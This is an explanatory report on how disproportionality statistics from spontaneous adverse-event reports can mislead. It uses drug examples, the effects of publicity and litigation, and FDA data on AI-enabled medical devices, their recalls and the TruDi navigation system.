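Dividing one odds ratio by another can also remove k. In Dutch reports on patients over 50, the odds ratio between diuretics (drugs that make the body lose water) and signs of heart failure was 1.29 in patients who did not take certain painkillers and 3.04 in those who did. Doctors may report heart failure selectively in patients on diuretics. If they do so to the same degree whether or not the patient takes these painkillers, the division cancels the bias, and the true association is about 2.35 times as strong in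 patients who take them.

The same method should work for software updates. An analyst could calculate one odds ratio for reports about tool A's old version and another for reports about the new version. If reporting habits stayed the same, the ratio of the two odds ratios would show how the mix of problems changed. A warning letter sent with the update would break that assumption.

### Why the ratio is not a risk

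Even with perfect reporting, these ratios would not be rates of harm. They describe the mix of problems among events, which can change while the risk of a given problem stays constant. Suppose the vendor repairs a fault that caused 20 of tool A's 28 reports of other problems. Missed findings now make up 12 of 20 reports, and the proportional ratio doubles to 12, although the tool misses as many findings as before.

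The opposite case, in which a tool gets worse overall but the ratios stay the same, is more dangerous. If an update makes every kind of failure five times as common, tool A will have 60 reports of missed findings out of 200, but the share will still be 30%, the proportional ratio 6 and the odds ratio 8.1. The ratios would also be the same whether tool A's original 40 reports came from 10,000 scans or 10 million.

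The odds ratio does estimate a ratio of risks under one strict condition. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) draws on the case-control study, in which researchers check whether people with a disease were exposed to a suspected cause more often than people without it. Reports of other problems can serve as the comparison group. If those problems occur equally often per scan with every product, and people are equally likely to report them, the number of reports is proportional to how much each product is used and can replace the missing denominator. Hospital network outages might come close to meeting this condition, but crashes and slow displays do not, because they depend on the software.

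Something other than the product can also cause a high ratio. In the Dutch data, the overall odds ratio between diuretics and signs of heart failure was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.05). Doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so the reports may reflect the disease, or a drug that did not work well enough. Similarly, an AI tool used mainly in emergency departments will collect more reports of deaths than an equally accurate tool used for routine screening.

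### Comparators, masking and duplicates

The choice of comparison products can create a signal or remove one. "Other imaging software" includes programs that only store or display scans and so cannot miss a bleed. Suppose 100 of the 960 comparison reports concern other detection tools, and 30 of those describe missed findings. Compared with these tools alone, tool A has a proportional ratio of 1. The original ratio was 6 mainly because tool A is a detection tool and most of the comparison reports concern other kinds of software.

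The best comparison is with a product used for the same purpose in the same patients. FDA reviewers compared propylthiouracil and methimazole, two drugs that doctors had used interchangeably for over 60 years to treat children with an overactive thyroid. Reports of severe liver injury were disproportionately frequent for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole. Comparing the two drugs showed that a safer alternative existed. A comparison with all other drugs would have shown only that propylthiouracil had a problem, which reviewers already expected.

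Masking occurs when reports about one product raise the background rate of a problem so much that another product's signal disappears. Suppose the database gains 200 reports about tool B, 150 of them about missed findings. The share of missed findings among products other than tool A rises from 5% to 17%, and tool A's ratio falls from 6 to 1.8, below the usual threshold, although nothing about tool A has changed. Analysts can check for masking by repeating the calculation without the products that dominate reports of the problem.

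Irrelevant reports about the product itself can also hide a signal. In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues studied "precautionary" drug reports, which lack a causal link to the drug but may accumulate through channels such as companies' patient support programs. If tool A's vendor filed 60 such reports on unrelated matters, missed findings would make up only 12 of its 100 reports, and the ratio would fall to 2.4.

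Duplicate reports usually raise the ratio. A doctor, a nurse, a lawyer, the patient and several companies may each report the same event. If tool A's 12 reports of missed findings describe only six events, each reported twice, the ratio falls from 6 to 3.5 once an analyst removes the duplicates. Shrinkage does little to correct this because it treats every report as separate evidence. A single event reported three times also meets the minimum of three cases.

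*Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, reports that 3.4 million of 21.6 million records from the FDA's drug database, or about 16%, were duplicates. The researchers identified duplicates by case number and kept one record for each case. This method would miss duplicates if two people reported the same event under different case numbers.

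### Tests against known drug harms

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on reports from 1996 to 1998 about 15 newly marketed drugs. The method produced 481 signals, about 32 per drug. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the ratio responds to real harms, but someone had to go through all 481 signals to find the 80 or so that might be new. Evans and colleagues had also chosen the drugs with the most reports, which favored the method.

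Bate and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their method to one quarterly update of the WHO database. The method highlighted 1,004 combinations of drug and reaction. Of these, 307 were potentially serious, and 53 of those involved new drugs. Only 12 of the 53 were missing from three standard reference sources. Filtering by seriousness and novelty therefore helped reduce a long list to one that experts could investigate.

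These two studies started with signals and tested which were real. They did not measure sensitivity, which is the share of real harms that the method would find. To measure that, researchers must start with harms that other evidence later confirmed and check whether the reports would have revealed them. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, tested the proportional reporting ratio this way, using 532 reactions that had been added to the official product information of 191 medicines. A comparable list for imaging AI would be very short.

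Routine screening did find some harms. According to *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007), the WHO method detected links between topiramate, an epilepsy drug, and glaucoma, and between a common class of antidepressants and withdrawal symptoms in newborns. The first vaccine signal that FDA staff detected with the empirical Bayes score alone was fever-related seizures in young children after a 2010–11 influenza vaccine. They had fixed the threshold and the comparison before looking at the data, which makes this result more convincing than one found after trying many settings. These successes don't show how many harms the methods missed.

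The freedom to choose comparators, time periods and thresholds has also led to poor research. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a surge of publications, several of which misread the ratios as proof of cause, rates of harm or a ranking of products by risk. In response, 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on READUS-PV, a checklist for publishing such analyses, with 14 items for the article and four for its abstract. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that the checklist covers what researchers should disclose, not how they should run the analysis. A study could satisfy every item and still use a poor comparator, although readers could notice this more easily. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that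 nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces false positives.

### What breaks with devices and AI

Comparisons among reports can work for devices. Sprint Fidelis wires, used in implanted defibrillators, could fracture and give patients unneeded shocks. The FDA recognized the problem in January 2007 by its usual methods. A later analysis of MAUDE, its public database of medical device reports, showed that data mining could have detected it in March 2006, ten months earlier. But this is a single case, and the analysts knew what they were looking for. In spring 2014, FDA staff routinely used the empirical Bayes score for drugs, but the data mining tools they listed for devices were still in development, even though the agency had received 670,000 device reports the year before.

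A fractured wire is relatively easy to detect by comparing reports because it is a distinctive event in an identifiable product. AI software has neither advantage. Published reviews of reports about AI devices have mostly classified the reports by reading them, and disproportionality analysis of such reports appears to be largely untried.

Many reports do not contain enough detail to fill in the table. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI functions, and 148 of them (34.5%) had too little information to determine whether AI had contributed. Suppose the same share of reports is unclear in the tool A example, about 14 of tool A's 40 reports and 331 of the other 960, and the analyst has counted them all under "any other problem". If all 14 were missed findings and none of the 331 were, the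 proportional ratio would be 13. In the reverse case, it would be below 0.8. The true ratio is probably well inside this range, but the range is wide enough to include both a severe problem and no problem.

Vague or overlapping problem codes can hide a signal even when every report is accurate. Suppose staff spread the missed findings evenly over four codes, such as "wrong output" and "delayed diagnosis". Each code then has three reports for Tool A and 12 for the other products. The proportional ratio is still 6 for each code, but the information component's lower limit falls below 0, so this method, which is designed to ignore small counts, flags none of them. Analysts can group related codes, but they should choose the groups before they calculate anything, because someone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that produces a signal.

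The number of reports per product may be the hardest limit to overcome. At a reporting rate of 6%, the faulty update to the head-scan tool from the earlier sections leads to about three reports of dangerous misses a year. The usual rule requires at least three reports. If reports arrive at random, this rule has a 58% chance of detecting the fault in the first year, and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about the accepted version in a year. The chance of detection falls to 8% if hospitals report 2% of misses and rises to 99% if they report 18%, a difference that better statistics cannot make up for.

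For software, the most useful comparison is often between versions, but analysts can't make it when reports omit the version number. Suppose tool A has 20 reports for an old version, 2 of them about missed findings, and 20 for a new version, 10 of them about missed findings. The odds of a missed finding among the reports are 2 to 18 for the old version and 10 to 10 for the new one, an odds ratio of 9. An analyst who does not know the versions sees 12 missed findings among 40 reports, which could equally come from a stable tool. The report's date is a weak substitute for the version number because hospitals install updates at different times.

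Finally, the comparison products may share the fault. Tool A had a ratio of 1 against other detection tools, which is reassuring only if those tools work properly. Several vendors might have trained their software on similar scans, or all of their tools might perform badly with a new scanner model. If the fault increases missed findings equally for all of them, each tool looks normal compared with the others. Tool A's ratio would again be high against a broader group that includes storage and display programs, but it would have been high before the fault too. An analyst would have to notice a rise over time in reports of missed findings across all the detection tools, and then determine whether the tools had become worse or people had begun to report more.

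## How does publicity change who reports what?

An alert, a news story or a lawsuit can raise each of the four shares that make up the reporting rate. A doctor who has read that a tool misses bleeds is more likely to look for missed bleeds, suspect the tool, consider the case worth reporting and know where to report it. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by such publicity rather than by more harm.

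Suppose the database holds 32 reports about tool A, 4 of them about missed findings. Among other imaging software the share is still 48 in 960, or 5%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 12.5% ÷ 5% = 2.5. The chi-squared value is about 3.5, just below the usual minimum of 4, so tool A does not meet the criteria for a signal. Then a news story triples the reports of tool A's missed findings, although the tool makes no more errors than before and all other reports stay the same. Tool A now has 12 such reports among 40 and a ratio of 6, as in the earlier example.

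Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports after an alert or news story. Notoriety bias is the distortion this rise causes in a disproportionality ratio, although *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats the two terms as synonyms. Litigation-driven reports come from lawyers or people involved in lawsuits, often months or years after the event. The Weber effect is a peak in reports early in a drug's life, which can occur without any alert or news story.

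### The early peak

In 1984 J.C.P. Weber observed that British reports about a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers increased for about two years after a drug's approval and then fell. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse*, point out that the fall came from mild reactions, while doctors continued to report serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate. Later summaries often leave this out. UK guidelines at the time also told prescribers to watch new drugs closely for two years, so the peak may partly reflect the end of that period.

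Hoffman and colleagues looked for the Weber effect in 334,984 FDA reports about 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically increased for about three quarters and then stayed level. Among the 42 drugs whose trend could be tested after the second year, reports fell significantly for 6 and rose significantly for 14. The study did not adjust for how many patients took each drug, so growing sales could have hidden a falling reporting rate. But an FDA study that did adjust for use also found no Weber effect in four blood pressure drugs.

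Some drugs still show the peak in reports. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of EU reports about three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found it for only one. Reports about a clinical AI tool could peak similarly after every major update if staff watch the new version closely and then lose interest. A fall in reports would then be weak evidence that the tool had improved.

### What happens after a safety alert

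Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied 100 drugs with FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they also set a "sham alert" five quarters before the real one and measured the change in reports around both dates. In the short term, total reports rose by at least 50% for 7 drugs after the real alert and for 7 after the sham. The median change was 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham alerts. For several drugs, though, reports of the specific event in the alert did rise sharply, and most of these events involved the heart or blood vessels.

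The design may have hidden other surges. The analysis of specific events included only those with at least five reports in both the quarter of the alert and the quarter before. This excluded events rarely reported before the alert, which have the most room to rise. The sham alerts were also an imperfect control, because their four-quarter follow-up ended just before the real alert. Reports may already have been rising by then, since a rise is one reason for the FDA to issue an alert. This could explain why, over four quarters, reports of the specific event rose by a median of 59% after sham alerts but fell by 5% after real ones. AdverseEvents, Inc., a company in which all the researchers declared a financial interest, funded both this study and the one on the Weber effect.

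In *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting to the Adverse*, Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020) compared each drug only with itself. For 16 FDA advisories, they calculated the odds that a report on the drug concerned the event in the advisory, and compared the two years before the advisory with the year after. The odds rose significantly after seven advisories, at least doubling after four of them. They did not change significantly after another seven, and the researchers could not evaluate the remaining two. The table shows the four large increases and two of the advisories without a significant change.

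| Drug and event | Share of the drug's reports, two years before | Share, year after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone, bladder cancer | 63 of 700 | 1,351 of 1,687 | 40.6 |
| Canagliflozin, fractures | 4 of 5,964 | 44 of 3,323 | 20.0 |
| Topiramate, cleft palate | 16 of 1,891 | 38 of 899 | 5.2 |
| Olmesartan, poor absorption of food | 63 of 526 | 69 of 200 | 3.9 |
| Ondansetron, irregular heartbeat | 81 of 724 | 35 of 326 | 1.0 |
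| Zolpidem, next-day impairment | 108 of 1,317 | 138 of 1,667 | 1.0 |

For pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, reports of bladder cancer rose from about 8 to 338 a quarter, while other reports stayed at roughly 80 a quarter. The odds ratio cannot cancel a change that is specific to one product and one problem. For olmesartan, quarterly reports of the event only about doubled, and the rest of the increase in the odds ratio came from a fall in other reports.

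### Lawsuits and advertising

Isotretinoin, an acne drug, is the clearest example of litigation causing a surge in reports. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found 2,214 reports of inflammatory bowel disease with isotretinoin in FDA data from 2003 to 2011. Lawyers sent 87.8% of them, but only 3.6% of reports about all drugs. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to 2024 and found 5,278 reports. About 86% dated from 2009 to 2014, when the manufacturers faced high-profile lawsuits, and fewer than ten have arrived each year since 2018.

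The odds ratio in the longer data was 579, one of the largest a drug safety analysis is likely to produce. Yet large studies that followed patients with acne have found no added risk from isotretinoin. One of them, *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, looked specifically at long-term treatment.

The old reports still affect new research. Ying, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-associated inflammatory bowel disease*, ranked isotretinoin as the strongest signal among drugs with at least 50 reports of bowel disease, without analyzing lawyers' reports separately. The signal also appeared in the EU's database, but not in Japan's. Chen and colleagues' figures show that 63% of the isotretinoin reports in the EU database came from outside the European Economic Area, so many may describe the same American cases. That would make the EU result a poor independent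 check.

Lawsuits seem to prompt more adverse event reports than lawyers' advertising does. In *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, Tippett and Chen (2020) compared 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs with a year of national television advertisements seeking clients for lawsuits. They found no significant link between the number of advertisements and the number of reports. The number of reports was about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and 9% higher after media coverage. Lawyers sent 6% of all reports but 68% of those about testosterone, in bursts that came many weeks after the advertising peaked. Tippett and Chen only tested for effects within two months, so they could have missed reports that lawyers filed later as their cases progressed.

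The evidence on devices is much thinner. In litigation over hip implants, a manufacturer argued that lawyers' advertising could explain a spike in complaints after a recall. In a case about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, an expert report described an "atypical surge" of reports after media attention in 2011. Publicity about mesh was widespread, since 88% of female urology patients in one survey had seen a lawyer's advertisement about it. But according to Tippett and Chen, the expert reports they reviewed in such lawsuits did not appear to include data on the amount of publicity. Their study left out nearly all devices, partly because the advertisements named a type of implant rather than a particular model.

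### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree partly because the products differ. A new warning about a risk that few people had suspected can prompt reports of many old cases, as may have happened with canagliflozin and fractures. A warning about a familiar risk may have no effect on reporting, or may even reduce it if doctors think the regulator already knows enough.

Reporting systems also change over time and differ between countries. By 2014 the FDA was receiving almost a million drug reports a year, so a surge that would have stood out in Weber's data might hardly affect the total. Japan runs a special vigilance program for newly marketed drugs. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues suggest in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (2015) that this program may influence how health professionals report. Reports prompted by lawsuits in one country can dominate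 its database but barely appear in another country's.

The studies also address different questions. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether alerts usually increase reporting, and it appears that they don't. An analyst investigating tool A needs to know whether one particular news story increased reporting, and an average over 100 drugs does little to show this. Moore and colleagues likewise conclude that each case needs its own evaluation.

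### How to check a surge

The simplest check is to compare reports before and after the publicity. If tool A had 4 reports of missed findings in the year before a news story and 12 in the year after, with 28 other reports in each year, the odds of a report being about a missed finding tripled. A rise that began before the story cannot be a response to it, but one that began afterwards could still reflect a real increase in missed findings if, for example, the vendor installed an update in the same month. Reports can also rise because more people are using a product. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in reports of hair loss with two diabetes and weight-loss drugs around the time of an FDA warning and heavy media attention, but many more people were also taking the drugs.

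Event dates can help separate old harm from new. If 8 of tool A's 12 later reports describe errors from before the news story, most of the surge is a backlog. Backlogs can also arise without publicity. In one quarter, the FDA received 26,000 reports of earlier events involving varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, because the reports had not reached its database properly before. Recent event dates are harder to interpret, because publicity also makes people more likely to report new errors. Dates are also often missing. In Ying and colleagues' study, 84% of the cases lacked usable dates for the start of treatment or the onset of disease.

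Separating reports by sender would have exposed the isotretinoin surge early. Removing the lawyers' bowel disease reports from Chen and colleagues' data reduces the odds ratio from 579 to about 87. That is still a very strong signal for a link that the patient studies did not find, so this check removes only part of the bias. Doctors and patients also hear about lawsuits, and nothing in their reports shows it. Only two of the pioglitazone reports in the year after the advisory had a code for litigation, although the drug later faced more than 10,000 lawsuits. *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia*, whose data also included many lawyers' reports, acknowledges that sensitivity analyses cannot fully remove the bias.

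An analyst can also look for spillover, a rise in reports of the same problem with similar products. After an FDA alert about cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, reports of severe muscle breakdown rose for other drugs in the same class. If a story about tool A makes radiologists more alert to missed findings with every tool, reports of missed findings might triple for all of them. Tool A's proportional ratio would then be 2.2 instead of 6, and its odds ratio would stay at its pre-story value of 2.7. Spillover suggests that attention has changed, but similar products can also share a real fault. The absence of spillover is only weak evidence of a real fault in tool A, because a story that names only tool A may affect only its reports.

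### When publicity reveals real harm

A stimulated report can still be accurate. If publicity leads hospitals to report more of the head-scan tool's dangerous misses, the additional reports describe real errors and bring the count closer to the true number. The larger count misleads only when someone compares it with last year's count or with the count for a competitor's tool that had no publicity.

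Lawsuits can reveal harm in the same way. Pioglitazone's manufacturer settled the bladder cancer cases for $2.4 billion in 2015. Moore and colleagues argue that mass litigation may reflect more serious and widespread harm, because lawyers found many patients whose evidence was credible enough to support a possible claim. Isotretinoin is a strong counterexample, since thousands of reports supported a link that studies of patients did not confirm. It would therefore be unwise either to discard every report that follows publicity or to take the total at face value. It is more useful to count the harm in a way that does not depend on who chose to report it.

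### A surge within days

Every hospital that uses a clinical AI system can hear news about it on the same day. Suppose a video about one missed bleed spreads widely while the head-scan tool is still at its accepted rate of 10 dangerous misses a year. Hospitals search their records for the past year, find half of the misses and report them. The FDA receives 5 reports within a few weeks, more than the 3 that the faulty update would produce in a whole year at normal reporting rates. An analyst who looked only at the count would conclude that the better version was the dangerous one. The analyst could avoid this mistake by checking the event dates, which would be spread over the whole year. Reports about any AI device that has been in the news, including the TruDi navigation device, need the same scrutiny.

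Public data may also speed up the cycle of publicity and reporting. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes a dashboard that the FDA launched in March 2026 to show drug reports in near real time. If device reports become equally visible, a surge in them could become news and lead to more reports.

A vendor can change reporting without any news by adding a prompt that asks users to report errors. The nearest equivalent for drugs is the EU's list of medicines under additional monitoring. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) followed 11 drug substances for a year before and after they joined the list. They found no significant immediate jump in reporting for any of them, but did find a gradual increase. An on-screen prompt could work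 much faster, because every user might see it the next morning.

The vendor could measure how the prompt affects reporting by turning it on at half of the hospitals first, while all of them use the same version of the software. If reports rise only at those hospitals, the prompt is the likely cause. Dangerous misses are too rare for this comparison, so the vendor would have to use reports of all problems and assume that the prompt affects reporting of serious errors to a similar degree. Analysts would also need to know when each hospital received the prompt, or they could easily mistake its effect for a fault in the software.

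## What have reports about AI devices revealed so far?

Several groups have searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for products that use AI. Each found between 266 and about 1,400 reports, most of them about a handful of products. Some reports describe serious faults, but few contain enough detail to show whether the AI was responsible.

### What the reports describe

The first systematic reading of such reports covered January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers searched MAUDE for 508 devices that earlier lists had described as using AI. They checked FDA and company documents to confirm that the devices with reports used machine learning. This left 266 reports about 25 devices. Manufacturers had sent 241 of them, hospitals and other facilities 11, and voluntary reporters 14.

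Most of these reports had little to do with machine learning. In 218 of them (82%), the device failed to capture data or captured faulty data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, and typical problems included scanner arms that moved by themselves and scans that stopped midway. Only 25 reports (9%) mainly concerned an algorithm's error. In one of these, software that estimates blood flow from heart scans found no significant problem in a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave much lower values, and the patient needed an emergency procedure on the heart's arteries.

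Forty-three reports described harm to patients. In 23 of them, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. Events that the researchers attributed to how someone used the device were about four times as likely to involve harm (10 of 18 reports) as events they attributed to the device itself (33 of 248). In five reports, people having a heart attack got a normal result from a consumer heart monitor. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer classed these events as use errors. At least one person delayed seeking care because of the result.

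The fourfold difference may partly reflect reporting rules. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt, so MAUDE contains many harmless malfunctions. Harmless misuse probably appears there less often. Manufacturers also wrote most of the reports, and they have an interest in blaming the user.

A larger study found a different mix of problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 with 943 reports. The largest group, 319 reports, concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes in patient samples, and most described misidentifications. Another 275 concerned a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, often because of incorrect readings.

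These totals depend strongly on which devices count as AI. The first reading excluded blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. In Babic and colleagues' data, the glucose monitor alone accounted for 29% of the reports.

Two other counts used different lists of devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices, which made up 5.2% of the devices in its sample. The largest count, in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), covers reports from 2021 to October 2025.

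| Source | Reports | Products | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First systematic reading | 266 | 25 devices | 25 mainly about an algorithm's error |
| *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* | 429 | Devices with AI functions | 148 with too little information to judge AI's role |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 489 | 36 devices | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
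| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 20 product types | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| Reuters | At least 1,401 | Devices on an FDA list of 1,357 | At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

The rising totals don't show that AI devices are becoming more dangerous, because the studies cover different periods and products. The studies also overlap, so adding their totals together would count many reports more than once.

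### A few products, and many blank fields

In Babic and colleagues' data, the two largest product types accounted for 63% of the reports and the four largest for 82%. The paper's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports contradicts its table, since four devices cannot have more reports than the four largest product types combined. Still, the reports are concentrated enough that an average over "AI devices" mostly describes a microbe identifier and a glucose monitor.

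A product can have many reports without being unusually dangerous, since it may be widely used or its manufacturer may be unusually careful about reporting. Some of the glucose reports came from users who had made a mistake, such as using expired test strips. A platform that lets clinicians monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

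Many reports also lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues compared the AI reports with those on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI device reports | Device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts for that field add up to only 65%. Both figures are well above the figure for devices in general. Part of the gap may come from the glucose monitor, whose reports often came from consumers. In one case the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, and in another the user never replied to the company's messages.

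Of the reports about AI devices, 32% have no event date, so an analyst cannot tell whether these reports describe events from before or after an update or a news story.

The event type in a report can be misleading even when it is filled in. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the device was involved. In one case, a husband called to report that his wife had died and mentioned her many other health problems. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative. The company investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst who had worked on the scan, not to the software. Counting only event types would have linked two deaths and an injury to AI.

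Manufacturers can also dispute reports of errors. Reuters found at least 16 reports that implantable heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain every case in full. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the reports whether the AI made one error or considerably more.

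### What recalls add

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that has a defect or breaks the rules. The product often stays in use, and for software the correction may be an update. Recalls vary widely in seriousness. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains that in the FDA's lowest recall class, the product is unlikely to cause any health problem. Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than single reports, because the company has acknowledged a problem. But a recall can happen only after someone has found the fault, and the number of recalls does not show how many patients were harmed.

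*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched FDA records for recalls of 950 AI devices and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them (6.3%). It counted each recall number once for every device covered, so a single recall of five devices would count as five events. Companies attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

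Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues describe this as about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. The comparison is of the share of recalls that came early, not a device's chance of being recalled, though news coverage has confused the two. Many AI devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the early share.

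A better measure accounts for how long each device has been on the market. On this measure, 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five years. About 41% of the devices recalled within five years were recalled in the first year, so recalls probably do concentrate early. Tests before release may have missed faults that became obvious in use, or companies may watch new products more closely.

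Lee and colleagues also found higher odds of recall for devices without reported clinical validation (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and for those made by publicly traded companies (5.9, 2.4 to 14.6). They suggest investors may push public companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users encounter each fault. Public companies accounted for 53% of the devices but nearly 99% of the recalled units.

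A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the link with clinical validation. It took its sample of 903 devices from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. By the end of August 2024, 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled. Ren and colleagues combined the recalls with MAUDE reports and with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups of devices. A ratio of 2 means that recalls occur at twice the rate in one group as in the other.

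| Device characteristic | Hazard ratio for recall | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| European safety notice but no MAUDE report | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Both a European notice and a MAUDE report | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| A reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| A report with insufficient information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
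| No information on whether a clinical study existed | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

Only the first two intervals exclude 1, the value for no difference. Ren and colleagues counted a characteristic as increasing risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a lenient standard. Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Most of that threefold difference disappeared in the model, which adjusted for hardware and shrank uncertain ratios toward 1. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio may partly reflect mechanical failures.

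The link between European notices and recalls is also partly circular, because companies issue these notices to announce corrective action. Ren and colleagues found use-related problems on file for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. They conclude that such problems most often triggered recalls, but their data don't establish this, because the problem on file could have been unrelated to the recall, or someone could have reported it afterwards.

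Many recalled devices had no earlier report for surveillance to find. Of the 43 devices, 29 had no matching MAUDE report, and 22 of those had no European notice either. The researchers matched records by company and device name, so they may have missed some matches. Still, companies seem to have found many faults through customer complaints, internal tests or other channels that never produced a public report.

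### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them after the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

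Reports rose from roughly 2.7 a year (8 in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), and chance cannot explain a ninefold rise. There were only 11 injuries, but if the yearly risk had stayed the same, the chance of at least 10 of them falling in the later period would be about 2%. The 2% figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because journalists searching more than a thousand devices will naturally pick out the one with the most striking increase.

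The rise could still have causes other than AI. If surgeons performed three times as many operations with TruDi and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold without any change in the system's safety. An investigator would first need the number of TruDi operations each year, which MAUDE does not record. The company could probably estimate it from sales and service records.

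The investigator would also need to sort the reports by the function that failed. Acclarent described the AI as software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Tracking an instrument's position is a separate task that a navigation system must perform with or without AI. The system could show the wrong position because of faulty tracking hardware, poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head, or the new software, if the update changed how the system processed or displayed positions. Reports that the planned path ran through the wrong structure would be stronger evidence of an AI error.

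Comparing the mix of reports before and after the change would not settle this, because there are too few early reports. If 2 of the 8 earlier reports and 50 of the 100 later ones concerned wrong positions, the odds ratio would be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 16, which is compatible with no change.

A comparison between software versions would be stronger. If some hospitals kept the old version after 2021, the investigator could compare their rate of errors per operation with the rate at hospitals that had updated, over the same months. Publicity and reporting habits would then affect both groups to a similar degree. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* dates one of the stroke patients' operations to June 2022, eight months after the public announcement, but only the system's own records, not the date, could confirm which version was running.

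Lawsuits could also have inflated the total by prompting reports, as could duplicates, so the investigator would need each report's event date and sender. Reuters' article cannot have prompted reports that the FDA received before it was published. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024, so the investigator should also check whether the new owner changed how staff decided which complaints to report. The two stroke cases are not independent evidence, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

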